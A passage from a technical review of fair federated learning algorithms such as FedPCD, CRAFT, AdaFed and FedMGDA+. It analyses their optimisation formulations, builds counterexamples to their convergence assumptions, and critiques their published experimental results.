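The projection makes v perpendicular to g_j. Later projections can undo earlier ones, so those against the clients with the highest losses come last. The server then averages the corrected updates and scales the result to the length of the plain average. The parameter α sets the share of clients, chosen for having the highest losses, that keep their original updates.

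With two conflicting clients and α = 0, averaging the repaired updates g_1′ and g_2′ harms neither client. Since g_2′ is perpendicular to g_1, the inner product of the average with g_1 is ½ g_1′ · g_1 = ½‖g_1′‖², which is never negative. The same holds for client 2.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FedMDFG*, point out that this protection fails with more than two clients. Suppose three clients, in order of increasing loss, have the gradients

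(−2, 1, 0.1), (−2, −1, 0.1) and (1, 0, 0.1).

A step against (0, 0, 1) would lower all three losses, but FedFV's direction raises client 3's loss at a rate of 0.12 per unit of distance, compared with 0.99 for the plain average. Client 3 has the highest loss, so the ordering is supposed to favour it. The repaired updates from clients 1 and 2 no longer oppose client 3, but two projections have turned client 3's own update more than 90° away from its gradient. If client 3 keeps its original update, the losses of clients 1 and 2 rise.

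FedFV's convergence theorem for more than two clients assumes convex losses and a repaired direction within 60° of the average gradient. In this example the angle is 72°, so the theorem does not apply.

### Fairness as an extra objective

FedMDFG solves the minimum-norm program but adds a vector to it when the losses are too uneven. Let F = (f_1, …, f_K) be the vector of client losses and φ its angle to the uniform vector. If φ exceeds a tolerance θ, or if a participating client's loss is above a reference level based on its past losses, the server computes

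h = c [ (Σ f_j / Σ f_j²) F − (1, …, 1) ],

with c > 0 chosen so that h has length 1. It then adds h_1 g_1 + … + h_K g_K to the client gradients and looks for a common descent direction for all K + 1 vectors.

For example, if there are two clients and client 2's loss is four times client 1's, h is proportional to (−4, 1). FedMDFG therefore requires client 2's loss to fall more than four times as fast as client 1's, which reduces φ. AdaFed with γ = 1 would keep the ratio of the rates at exactly four, which leaves φ unchanged.

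Pan, Wang and colleagues state that such a direction exists whenever the model is not Pareto stationary, but there are exceptions. Suppose two clients have the same gradient g and losses of 1 and 2. Any small step that lowers one loss lowers the other by the same amount, which makes them less equal in relative terms. The extra vector is then a negative multiple of g, so the program returns d = 0 and training stops, even though both losses could still fall.

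FedMDFG also searches for a suitable step size. The server sends d to the clients and proposes a long step, which it halves until every participant's loss has fallen by enough and, if the extra objective is active, φ has shrunk. For each trial, a client evaluates its loss and returns one number, which uses little bandwidth but requires a pass through the client's data. Because the search checks the losses themselves, it guards against overlong steps and misleading pseudo-gradients. However, if no trial passes, the server chooses a step by its effect on the total loss, and an individual client's loss can still rise.

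Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *FedLF* that FedMDFG's extra objective can push nearly equal losses apart. The tolerance θ is meant to prevent this, but it complicates the convergence proof. *FedLF* instead minimises a fixed objective, −cos φ. Their formula implies that the gradient of this objective is FedMDFG's extra vector multiplied by sin φ / ‖F‖, so it points the same way but shrinks to zero as the losses become equal.

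Since short vectors have the most influence on the minimum-norm solution, this change makes the problem worse. Suppose clients 1 and 2 have losses of 1.01 and 1 and perpendicular gradients of length 1, and the model is treated as a single layer. FedLF's direction then lowers client 1's loss about 400 times as fast as client 2's. FedLF also scales d to the length of the average gradient, so a step size of 0.1 takes the losses to roughly 0.94 and 1.00, and the gap grows sixfold. With FedMDFG's extra vector, client 1's loss would fall only 2.4 times as fast as client 2's, and even a tolerance of 1° would switch the extra objective off. If the losses are exactly equal, FedLF's extra gradient is zero and training stops, however high the losses are. Noise makes exact equality unlikely in practice, but a new network can start close to it.

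FedLF also solves a separate program for each layer of the network, using only that layer's part of each gradient. Pan, Li and colleagues argue that layers do different jobs, so a direction that helps a client overall may still damage what one layer does for it. To first order, however, a client's loss changes by the sum of the layers' contributions. If a direction raises a client's loss by 1 through one layer and lowers it by 3 through another, the client is better off, but FedLF rules that direction out. Layers with few parameters can also stall, because their gradients cancel more easily. FedLF then merges the stalled layer with a neighbour and solves again.

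### The average as the main objective

*Multi-objective federated learning* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives the average loss priority. Its method, FedMC, adjusts the global gradient to reduce its conflict with the client gradient that deviates from it most, which does not by itself protect the other clients. The adjustment speeds up clients that start badly and slows the early progress of those that start well, though the latter eventually reach the accuracy they would have had without it. FedMC+ adds a decaying hyperparameter, a sliding window and a rule for selecting clients with balanced data.

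FedPCD sets a requirement for every client. Let u_k = g_k / ‖g_k‖ be client k's update scaled to unit length, and let a be the FedAvg update, also scaled to unit length. Irshaid and colleagues solve

minimise ½‖d − a‖², subject to u_k · d ≥ δ for every client k,

and then scale d to the length of the original average. They tested thresholds δ from 0.005 to 0.1. If the average already meets every requirement, the server uses it unchanged. Otherwise,

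d = a + μ_1 u_1 + … + μ_K u_K,

where no μ_k is negative and only clients whose requirements bind have a positive one. Like the minimum-norm weights, the μ_k solve a quadratic program with K unknowns:

minimise ½‖Σ μ_k u_k‖² − Σ μ_k (δ − u_k · a), subject to μ_k ≥ 0.

How much the average affects the update depends on how strongly the clients disagree. Let m be the length of the minimum-norm direction for the unit-length updates, which is the highest rate per unit of distance that all clients can reach together. Any d that meets the requirements must be at least δ/m long. When m is much smaller than δ, such a d is so much longer than a that a hardly affects its direction. If FedPCD's solution is scaled by m/δ, it lies within m/δ of the unit vector in the minimum-norm direction, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. With δ = 0.02 and m = 0.002, the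 angle between FedPCD's solution and the minimum-norm direction is less than 6°.

FedPCD therefore follows the average while the clients broadly agree and shifts towards the compromise as the model approaches Pareto stationarity. Once the model is Pareto stationary, no direction meets the requirements, and the published algorithm does not handle that case.

### Exact targets or minimum rates

CRAFT prescribes each client's rate exactly. Wang and colleagues solve

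minimise ½‖d − v‖², subject to u_k · d = ρ_k for every client k,

where ρ_k is client k's share of the participants' data. The reference v is the previous round's global update scaled to unit length, or zero in the first round. Since the shortest correction to v is a combination of the client updates, the solution has a closed form. If U is the matrix whose columns are the u_k,

d = v + U (UᵀU)⁻¹ (ρ − Uᵀv).

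The server solves one K × K linear system. Wang and colleagues apply the formula to each layer separately and suggest leaving out clients whose update for that layer is close to zero.

Rearranging the formula shows what the reference does:

d = U (UᵀU)⁻¹ρ + (the part of v perpendicular to every current update).

The term with ρ is the direction used by ConFIG, the method on which CRAFT builds. Apart from its length, it is also the linear-solve direction from AdaFed with r_k = ρ_k ‖g_k‖, so it can give clients negative weights, with the same waste as before. If we treat the updates as gradients, the part of v that remains changes no participant's loss to first order, yet it can be the larger part of the step. With ten perpendicular updates and equal amounts of data, the term with ρ has length 0.32, while that part can be as long as 1.

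Equality constraints can also reduce a client's progress. If the reference gives a client a rate of 0.8 and the target is 0.1, CRAFT lowers the rate to 0.1, whereas a minimum rate of 0.1 would leave the reference unchanged.

Irshaid and colleagues prove that, with the same reference v and the same targets b_k, inequalities never need a larger correction. Let d_= be the point closest to v with u_k · d = b_k for every client, and d_≥ the closest point with u_k · d ≥ b_k. Since d_= also satisfies the inequalities, d_≥ can't be further from v than d_= is. We can also bound the difference. Every point on the segment from d_≥ to d_= satisfies the inequalities, so moving from d_≥ towards d_= can't reduce the distance to v. This means that (d_≥ − v) · (d_= − d_≥) ≥ 0, and expanding the square gives

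‖d_= − v‖² ≥ ‖d_≥ − v‖² + ‖d_= − d_≥‖².

The correction is strictly smaller with inequalities unless the two solutions coincide.

Sometimes only the inequalities can be met. In Irshaid and colleagues' example, three clients have the unit updates

(1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2,

and each has the target δ. The direction (δ, δ) gives the first two clients exactly δ and the third 1.41δ, which satisfies the inequalities. The first two equalities allow no other direction, so the third equality cannot hold. CRAFT then falls back on least squares, which gives rates of 0.85δ, 0.85δ and 1.21δ. All three clients still gain, but not at the prescribed rates.

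In a large network exact dependence of this kind is unlikely, but near-dependence is enough for equalities to slow every client's improvement. If the third update has a small component in a new dimension, so that it becomes (0.704, 0.704, 0.1), the equalities now have a solution, (δ, δ, −4.07δ). Per unit of distance, this direction lowers each client's loss at 0.23 times the length of that client's gradient. Its third component only reduces the third client's improvement to match the others'. The shortest direction that meets the inequalities is still (δ, δ, 0), which raises the factors to 0.71, 0.71 and 0.99.

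The proof doesn't rank CRAFT and FedPCD themselves, because they use different references and targets. For the two gradients used throughout, (1, 0) and (−2, 2), with equal weights and losses of 1 and 4, the methods give these rates per unit of distance:

| Direction | Client 1 | Client 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.45 | 2.68 | 1.12 |
| Minimum norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| FedFV, α = 0 | 0.20 | 1.57 | 0.88 |
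| FedMDFG | 0.08 | 1.83 | 0.96 |
| FedLF, one layer | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.97 |
| CRAFT | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.73 |
| FedPCD, δ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.77 | 0.94 |

FedMDFG, FedLF and FedPCD give similar rates for different reasons. FedMDFG and FedLF favour client 2 because its loss is higher, and they would favour client 1 if the losses were swapped. FedPCD favours client 2 because the average does, and it would choose the same direction after the swap. Its constraints prevent harm to the worst-off client but don't give that client priority. (CRAFT's reference has no effect here because the two updates already span the plane.)

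### Remembering absent clients

None of these constraints protects a client that the server did not sample. All the methods in the table apart from plain averaging and the minimum-norm method can carry over information from earlier rounds, but they differ in what they keep:

- FedFV stores each client's latest update. For each recent round, starting with the oldest, it adds up the stored updates that conflict with the current direction and projects the direction away from their sum.
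- FedMDFG adds the old gradients of clients that took part in the previous round but are now absent to its quadratic program.
- FedLF looks further back. Its window is the number of clients seen so far divided by the number now taking part, which is roughly how long a client waits to be sampled again. With 100 clients and ten per round, this is ten rounds.
- FedPCD turns each update stored from the last H rounds into a requirement, but computes the average from current participants only.
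- CRAFT stores no individual updates. Its reference carries over only the part of the previous direction that is perpendicular to all current updates.

FedFV's corrections for absent clients can reintroduce conflicts with participating clients. Suppose the combined direction is (1, 0.1) and a participating client has the gradient (0, 1), so its loss would fall. If an absent client's stored update is (−1, −1), the projection changes the direction to (0.45, −0.45), which raises the participating client's loss. FedMDFG and FedPCD avoid this by including old and new updates in a single optimisation problem.

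More requirements can also move the update further from the average. In the earlier example with 100 clients, about 59 of the 69 clients whose updates FedPCD holds are absent. If all the updates are perpendicular to one another, the average has zero inner product with the absent clients' updates, and meeting their requirements takes a correction of length δ√59, or about 7.7δ. This is 0.08 for δ = 0.01 and 0.77 for δ = 0.1, compared with a length of 1 for the scaled average.

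Old updates also go stale as the model moves. If client k's gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and the model has moved a distance D since the server received g_k, then the current gradient's inner product with d is at least

g_k · d − LD‖d‖.

If the cosine between g_k and d is 0.02, this stays positive only while D is below 0.02‖g_k‖/L. When the client's loss is a round quadratic bowl, ‖g_k‖/L is the distance from the model to the client's optimum, so the guarantee ends once the model has moved 2% of that distance. The client may still benefit after that, but the stored update is no longer enough to show it.

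A stale update can also hide a real conflict or create a false one. In the one-parameter example, client 1's loss is t² and client 2's is 4(1 − t)². Suppose client 1 last took part at t = −0.5, where increasing t would lower its loss, and the model is now at t = 0.3, where increasing t would raise it. Client 1's stored gradient still has the same sign as client 2's, so the server detects no conflict. Now suppose client 1 last took part at t = 1.5 and the model is at t = −0.2. Increasing t would lower both losses, but client 1's stored gradient has the opposite sign to client 2's, and FedPCD's program has no solution.

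### Can every client's gradient vanish?

Irshaid and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, FedPCD drives every client's gradient to zero. This is much stronger than Pareto stationarity, which allows non-zero gradients to cancel. The theorem covers full participation, full-batch training and no memory of past rounds. Its crucial assumption is that, for some fixed γ > 0, the cosine between d and each non-zero client update is at least γ in every round.

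With one local step, the proof is short. Let ḡ = Σ λ_k g_k be the average gradient and S = Σ λ_k ‖g_k‖ the average gradient length. The assumption implies that ‖ḡ‖ ≥ γS, so the client gradients can't cancel. Since d has the same length as ḡ, a step size η of at most γ/L gives

f(w − ηd) ≤ f(w) − ½ηγ²S².

Adding this up over all rounds gives

Σ S² ≤ 2 (f(w_0) − f_min) / (ηγ²),

where f_min is a lower bound on the average loss. The sum is finite, so S must go to zero, and with it every client's gradient. The average of S² over T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The theorem also allows several local steps if the local step size is small enough.

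The same inequality limits how many rounds the assumption can hold. Suppose no model makes all the client gradients zero, and the model stays in a bounded region. Then S never drops below some positive number s, and the assumption can hold for at most 2(f(w_0) − f_min)/(ηγ²s²) rounds. Otherwise, the average loss would fall below its minimum. In the one-parameter example, starting from t = −1 with equal weights and η = 1/8, this limit is 129 rounds, but the assumption fails after one round because the first step takes the model to t = 0.125, where the two gradients have opposite signs.

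The alignment can also fade gradually. In the earlier two-parameter example, with losses ½(x² + y²) and ½((x − 1)² + y²), FedPCD started from (0.5, 1) moves the model straight down to (0.5, 0), by symmetry. Both clients' losses fall in each round, but the cosine between d and either gradient is y/√(0.25 + y²), which goes to zero with y. At (0.5, 0), both client gradients still have length 0.5. FedPCD reaches a good compromise, but the theorem doesn't apply. Irshaid and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is restrictive and that clients need not have a common stationary point.

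CRAFT's convergence theorem implies a similar restriction. It assumes that d can always meet the targets exactly and that its length never exceeds some bound B. Together, these assumptions keep the cosine between d and every client's update at or above the smallest ρ_k divided by B. In the two-parameter example at (0.5, 0.01), meeting targets of ½ requires a direction of length 25, although the average gradient has length 0.01. Clipping d to limit its length would make it miss the targets. Wang and colleagues account for this with an error term, which need not vanish.

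FedPCD's assumption is reasonable if the clients share an optimum w*. If all losses are also strongly convex with constant σ, the direction w − w* has a cosine of at least σ/L with every client gradient, so m is at least σ/L. FedPCD's solution has length at most 2 + δ/m, so its cosine with every client gradient is at least δ/(2 + δL/σ). Deep networks have non-convex losses, but a network that fits every client's data perfectly is also a common stationary point. The theorem is therefore most plausible for clients whose conflicts are temporary, and not for clients that attach different labels to the same picture.

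## What do the experiments show about fairness and accuracy?

The published experiments give little evidence that the quadratic program itself makes a shared model fairer or more accurate. The scaling of the updates, the server's step size and the memory of absent clients seem to matter more, and most comparisons change several of these at once. The inventors of competing methods also ran the four main comparisons, and each team's own method did best on most measures.

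### The first FedMGDA+ experiments

In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and four random seeds. Two of their baselines help to separate the effect of scaling the updates from that of solving the quadratic program. One scales the updates to unit length and averages them, with the same choice of server steps as FedMGDA+. The other, FedMGDA, solves the quadratic program on unscaled updates. The table shows the results when a fifth of the clients took part in each round. Where several server steps were available, it shows the one with the highest mean accuracy. Accuracies are in per cent and spreads in percentage points.

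| Method | Mean, batches of 10 | Spread | Worst 5% | Mean, full batches | Spread | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.83 | 13.17 | 46.95 | 67.84 | 13.83 | 42.98 |
| Average of unit-length updates | 70.52 | 15.22 | 39.48 | 69.03 | 14.17 | 42.45 |
| FedMGDA | 66.50 | 23.22 | 19.48 | 65.18 | 16.52 | 33.95 |
| FedMGDA+ | 70.64 | 16.23 | 35.95 | 70.14 | 13.53 | 44.93 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in how the server weights the unit-length updates. Solving the quadratic program raised the mean by 0.1 points with small batches and by 1.1 points with full batches.

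The same experiments happen to show how noisy the results are. Hu and colleagues also ran a version of FedMGDA+ with a penalty that keeps each client's model close to the shared one. With full batches, each client takes a single step per round, starting from the shared model, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so the two versions are the same algorithm. Even so, at equal server steps their worst-5% accuracies differed by up to 3.5 points and their mean accuracies by up to 0.9, so an advantage of 1.1 points is barely larger than the noise in mean accuracy.

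Scaling had a bigger effect. With small batches, the worst 5% of clients reached 19.48% accuracy under FedMGDA and 35.95% under FedMGDA+, which is consistent with the tendency of short gradients to control the minimum-norm direction. But these clients did better still under plain FedAvg (46.95%) and the best q-FFL run (48.42%). With a tenth of the clients in each round, FedMGDA+ reached its highest mean accuracy, 71.15%, though its spread was 13.7 points, compared with 12.4 for the most even q-FFL run.

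Hu and colleagues tested inflated losses on census data, with one client holding 413 records of people with doctorates and another holding 32,148 records of everyone else. When the small client added a constant to its loss, AFL's accuracy on that client fell from 77.90% to 74.25%. A large enough constant reduced q-FFL's accuracy, with q = 5, from 76.80% to 73.48%. FedMGDA+ stayed at 76.58% whatever the constant, as its design implies. However, the small client had nothing to gain from more influence, because it has too few records and training on them alone gives only 72.82%.

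### AdaFed's comparison

Mohajer Hamidi and Yang (2024) compared AdaFed with other fair methods in eleven settings on seven datasets, using five seeds per setting. Ten of the settings included FedMGDA+. AdaFed had a higher mean accuracy than FedMGDA+ in eight of these, and its accuracy varied less across clients in all ten. The worst-off clients also had higher accuracy under AdaFed in all seven settings for which the paper reports it.

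The results for CIFAR-100 with ten clients, all of them present in every round, are typical. The worst tenth is here a single client.

| Method | Mean | Spread | Worst client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 30.05 | 4.03 | 25.20 |
| FedMGDA+ | 29.12 | 4.17 | 25.67 |
| TERM | 30.34 | 3.51 | 27.03 |
| AdaFed | 31.42 | 3.03 | 28.91 |

AdaFed's advantage over other methods varied widely. On an uneven split of FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, its mean accuracy was 92.21%, compared with 85.41% for FedMGDA+. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10, accuracy for the worst-performing tenth of clients was 57.88% with AdaFed and 57.70% with q-FFL.

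More local training also shrank AdaFed's lead. With one local epoch per round on CIFAR-100, AdaFed's worst client was 1.9 points ahead of TERM's. With twenty, it was 0.3 points ahead, and TERM had the higher mean accuracy (31.15% against 30.41%). This is consistent with pseudo-gradients becoming less accurate as clients train for longer, although the experiment did not measure that directly.

### Spreads that contradict the other columns

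Some of these published spreads are impossible. Suppose the worst tenth of clients averages a points below the mean, and the best tenth averages b points above it. The remaining clients must balance the difference, so the spread σ satisfies

σ² ≥ 0.1a² + 0.1b² + (0.1(b − a))² / 0.8.

Equality holds only if all clients in each of the three groups have the same accuracy. The limit also applies to tables where every column is an average over seeds. Clothing1M, in the last two rows below, is a set of shopping-website photographs, many with wrong labels.

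| Data | Method | Smallest possible spread | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 clients | FedMGDA+ | 3.61 | 4.17 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 clients | AdaFed | 3.04 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 clients | FedMGDA+ | 5.23 | 5.41 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 clients | AdaFed | 5.20 | 4.45 |
| Clothing1M | FedAvg | 10.86 | 13.25 |
| Clothing1M | AdaFed | 9.14 | 5.17 |

In the second row, AdaFed could reach 3.04 only if its other eight clients tied exactly. The gap on Clothing1M is much too large to come from rounding.

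On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, every method's published spread is too small to match the other columns. AdaFed's is 3.01 points, but its accuracies for the worst and best 5% of clients imply a spread of at least 6.2. The squares of the published spreads (12.5 for FedAvg, 11.4 for FedMGDA+ and 9.1 for AdaFed) would fit, so the published values may be square roots of the actual spreads. On Shakespeare with 31 clients, the spreads are too large. AdaFed's worst and best tenths of clients are about two points apart, at 53.79% and 55.86%, yet its published spread is 6.55. The same table lists a mean of 60.74% for Ditto, which trains a personal model for each client alongside the shared one, but Ditto's best tenth reached only 55.92%.

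The errors make the spread column poor evidence, but they don't show that AdaFed is less fair than its rivals. The worst-client accuracies are a better guide, since no similar contradiction involves them specifically. On Clothing1M, AdaFed's worst tenth of clients reached 49.91%, compared with 43.09% for FedAvg, at nearly the same mean accuracy.

### The formula without the loss weighting

Setting γ = 0 removes AdaFed's loss weighting but keeps its closed form. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang included this value when they tuned γ, so we can compare the results with those for FedMGDA+.

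| Data | Mean, γ = 0 | Mean, FedMGDA+ | Spread, γ = 0 | Spread, FedMGDA+ | Worst 10%, γ = 0 | Worst 10%, FedMGDA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | 59.88 | 62.05 | 4.89 | 4.88 | 48.12 | 52.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 clients | 29.41 | 29.12 | 4.45 | 4.17 | 24.41 | 25.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 clients | 17.05 | 20.15 | 6.71 | 5.41 | 10.04 | 11.12 |
| Shakespeare, 31 clients | 48.40 | 53.08 | 13.5 | 8.14 | 44.12 | 52.84 |
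| Shakespeare, 20 clients | 48.80 | 50.41 | 1.58 | 1.09 | 46.23 | 48.18 |
| TinyImageNet, 20 clients | 13.25 | 14.00 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 9.82 | 9.88 |

In the ten settings that include both methods, the closed-form formula with γ = 0 had a higher mean than FedMGDA+ in three, by at most 0.32 points, and a lower spread in one. Its worst clients did worse in all seven settings that report them. (The spread of 4.89 in the first row is too low, since the other columns imply at least 5.04.) The formula alone is therefore mostly no better than FedMGDA+ and sometimes clearly worse. AdaFed's gains appear only once γ is positive. On CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the worst client's accuracy rose from 48.12% at γ = 0 to 54.55% at γ = 1 and 58.24% at γ = 5, then fell to 51.74% at γ = 10.

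The comparison doesn't show that the loss weighting produces the gains or that negative weights make the bare formula worse, because the methods also differ in scaling. FedMGDA+ scales updates to unit length and AdaFed doesn't, so AdaFed with γ = 0 resembles FedMGDA more closely than FedMGDA+. In the 2020 experiments, omitting this scaling alone lowered mean accuracy by several points and accuracy for the worst clients by many more.

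Mohajer Hamidi and Yang also tuned FedMGDA+, trying five values of ε, which limits how far the weights may move from their preset values, and reporting the best result. On TinyImageNet they chose 0.05. With equal preset weights for twenty clients, this caps each weight at 0.1, which keeps the method fairly close to plain averaging. The FedMGDA+ row therefore doesn't show how the unrestricted quadratic program would perform.

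Changing γ changes the length of AdaFed's direction as well as where it points. If every client has the same loss f, the length is proportional to f^(−γ). A new ten-class classifier has a loss of about 2.3, so for the same gradients, γ = 5 makes the step about 64 times shorter than γ = 0 does. Once the losses have fallen to 0.5, γ = 5 makes it 32 times longer. The parameter therefore acts partly as a schedule for the server's step size, which was not in the tuning grid. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, AdaFed reached a mean accuracy of 40% in about 400 rounds and the other methods in about 900, but we can't determine from these runs whether AdaFed needed fewer rounds because of its better direction or its different schedule.

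The gain at γ = 0.01, the smallest positive value tested, is especially hard to attribute to the loss weighting. On Shakespeare with 31 clients, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 0.01 raised mean accuracy from 48.40% to 53.55%. Yet if one client's loss is twice another's, γ = 0.01 makes the larger loss fall only 0.7% faster than the smaller one. Such a small change in the rates can change the update direction sharply if the gradients are nearly linearly dependent. Otherwise, noise or a numerical problem at γ = 0 is a more likely explanation.

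A cleaner experiment would divide the gradients by f_k^γ, compute both the minimum-norm direction and AdaFed's direction from these scaled gradients, and rescale both directions to the same length. Any remaining difference would come from allowing negative weights.

### The 2026 comparison with eighteen settings

In 2026, Irshaid and colleagues tested their method, FedPCD, against ten others on three image datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST. They split each dataset among 100 clients at three levels of unevenness and sampled either 5% or 10% of the clients per round, which makes eighteen settings. For each of five random seeds, all the methods started from the same model and used the same data split and sequence of sampled clients. This pairing removes much of the noise that affected the earlier comparisons.

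FedPCD had the highest mean accuracy in all eighteen settings and the highest worst-10% accuracy in seventeen. Its lead in mean accuracy doesn't depend on choosing the threshold δ separately for each setting, because δ = 0.02 gave the highest mean in all eighteen. But the lead was sometimes tiny. On the mildest CIFAR-10 split with 5% participation, FedPCD with δ = 0.02 reached 76.79% and CRAFT reached 76.76%.

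The methods differed most on the most uneven split. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Method | Mean, 5% of clients | Spread | Worst 10% | Mean, 10% of clients | Spread | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedMGDA+ | 39.39 | 13.90 | 16.09 | 40.33 | 13.45 | 15.82 |
| FedAvg | 48.09 | 19.55 | 18.74 | 57.47 | 15.93 | 29.93 |
| CRAFT | 65.10 | 15.51 | 31.96 | 73.67 | 11.92 | 48.84 |
| FedLF | 65.59 | 13.00 | 38.58 | 74.62 | 8.88 | 56.93 |
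| FedPCD | 71.90 | about 10 | 52.88 | 74.84 | 8.89 | 58.03 |

FedMGDA+ has a lower spread of accuracy across clients than FedAvg here, but its worst clients do worse. The spread is lower mainly because the better-served clients have lost accuracy.

AFL shows the same effect more strongly on CIFAR-100. It had the lowest spread of any method in all six settings, but its mean accuracy ranged from 5.64% to 14.55%, while the best method's ranged from 18.33% to 36.47%. On the most uneven split with 5% participation, AFL's spread was 6.72 points and FedPCD's was about 12, but the worst tenth of AFL's clients had zero accuracy. FedPCD is fairer than AFL by Jain's index, which measures the spread relative to the mean. It scores up to 0.70, while AFL scores 0.41. AFL's accuracy may be low partly because it converges slowly and the run lasted only 500 rounds.

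Ditto adds little to the comparison. Its reported results on Fashion-MNIST are identical to FedAvg's in every setting, presumably because Ditto trains its shared model the same way and Irshaid and colleagues evaluated only that model.

Irshaid and colleagues chose their ten baselines from methods with public code, and AdaFed was not among them. AdaFed's 2024 scores can't be compared with their results, because the networks, data splits and numbers of rounds were different.

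### How much comes from remembering absent clients

FedPCD protects recently absent clients as well as those taking part. When Irshaid and colleagues removed its memory of absent clients, mean accuracy on the most uneven CIFAR-10 split with 10% participation fell from 74.84% to 59.26%, less than two points above FedAvg. Accuracy for the worst tenth of clients fell from 58.03% to 29.65%, slightly below FedAvg's 29.93%. The researchers retuned the threshold δ for the version without memory, so an unsuitable threshold doesn't explain the drop.

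Protecting only the clients in the current round achieved very little, because the plain average can already help all of them. If ten clients send perpendicular updates of equal length, the inner product between the average and each client's update, with both scaled to unit length, is 0.32. That is well above 0.1, the largest threshold tested, so FedPCD leaves the average unchanged. Absent clients are most at risk, because when only ten clients take part and each holds few classes, the model can improve on those classes while getting worse at the rest.

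Other ablations support this explanation. When the server kept its memory but δ was set to 0, which prevents remembered clients' losses from rising to first order but doesn't require them to fall, mean accuracy was still 74.31%. Replacing the average as the reference reduced it more, to 70.75%. Extending the memory helped most over the first few remembered rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, remembering three to five rounds gave most of the gain in mean accuracy.

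The methods closest to FedPCD also carried information between rounds. Irshaid and colleagues gave FedFV and FedLF the same ten-round history. CRAFT remembers only the previous global update, yet on this split it reached 73.67%, more than 14 points above the version of FedPCD without memory. One stored vector may therefore provide much of the benefit, although CRAFT also corrects each layer separately. FedMGDA+ and FedAvg had no memory, so the large gaps in the table are weak evidence on whether a server should compromise among clients or correct the average.

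Wang and colleagues measured how CRAFT's two additions affect accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. Without them, CRAFT becomes ConFIG, which uses a closed-form direction and starts afresh each round. The table gives mean accuracy after 500 rounds.

| Version | 10 clients per round | 50 clients per round | 100 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 26.0 | 33.7 | 35.6 |
| ConFIG | 30.0 | 54.5 | 52.5 |
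| With previous update | 36.1 | 61.3 | 46.2 |
| Layer by layer | 29.7 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Both (CRAFT) | 41.7 | 73.1 | 80.6 |

Starting from the previous update raised the accuracy of the layer-by-layer version by 11 to 12 points at every level of participation. Without separate layers, it raised accuracy with 10 or 50 clients but lowered it with 100. Because the effect of this memory varies, one cannot remove it from CRAFT's score by subtracting a fixed amount.

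CRAFT's lead over FedAvg also varies between research groups. It was 45 points in this experiment, with a tenth of the clients in each round, but about 10 points when Irshaid and colleagues used the same degree of unevenness and the same participation rate with a different network and 100 clients. Small test sets also inflate the spread here. If CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are divided among 1,000 clients, each has about ten, and a model with an 80.6% chance of being right on each image would show a spread of 12.5 points, compared with CRAFT's published spread of 15.9.

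### Did FedMGDA+ get a suitable step?

The 2026 results for FedMGDA+ are hard to reconcile with those from 2020. In the original experiments, FedMGDA+ performed about as well as FedAvg. Irshaid and colleagues found it 17 points behind FedAvg with 10% participation, even on the mildest CIFAR-10 split (55.96% against 72.94%).

The server's step size is a plausible cause. FedMGDA+ discards the lengths of the updates, so the server has to set the scale of each step. Hu and colleagues tuned the initial step and its decay, and a bad choice could ruin training, as the collapse to 6.5% showed. Irshaid and colleagues tuned only ε. For CIFAR-10, they report a learning rate of 0.05 for both clients and server. If FedMGDA+ used this value, the model could move at most 0.05 per round, since an average of unit-length updates is no longer than 1. The best runs in 2020 started with a step of 1 or 1.5.

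The results offer some support for this explanation. Doubling the number of clients per round raised FedAvg's accuracy on the most uneven CIFAR-10 split by 9.4 points but FedMGDA+'s by only 0.9, which suggests that something other than the choice of direction was limiting FedMGDA+. The CIFAR-100 results are evidence against the explanation, because the stated rate there is even lower, at 0.01, yet FedMGDA+ beat FedAvg on the two milder splits. On the mildest, with 5% participation, it reached 22.36% accuracy and FedAvg reached 19.60%. Only a run with a tuned server step could show whether the explanation is right.

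Step length also complicates the most direct recent comparison of a closed form (ConFIG) with the quadratic program (FedMGDA+). On CIFAR-10, with 100 of 1,000 clients per round, Wang and colleagues report accuracy of 52.5% for ConFIG, 35.6% for FedAvg and 23.5% for FedMGDA+. The order was the same on FEMNIST, at 60.0%, 57.0% and 38.6%. ConFIG and FedMGDA+ both scale updates to unit length, and neither uses information from earlier rounds, so this comparison avoids two of the problems with AdaFed at γ = 0.

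But the two methods give steps of very different lengths when clients' updates conflict. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and their unit-length updates have a cosine of −0.98. Both methods give the direction halfway between the updates, but the minimum-norm vector has length 0.1, while the ConFIG vector must have length 5 to reach its prescribed rates. With the same server step size, ConFIG would therefore move the model fifty times as far. This difference could produce a gap of 29 points in accuracy even in rounds where both methods give the same direction.
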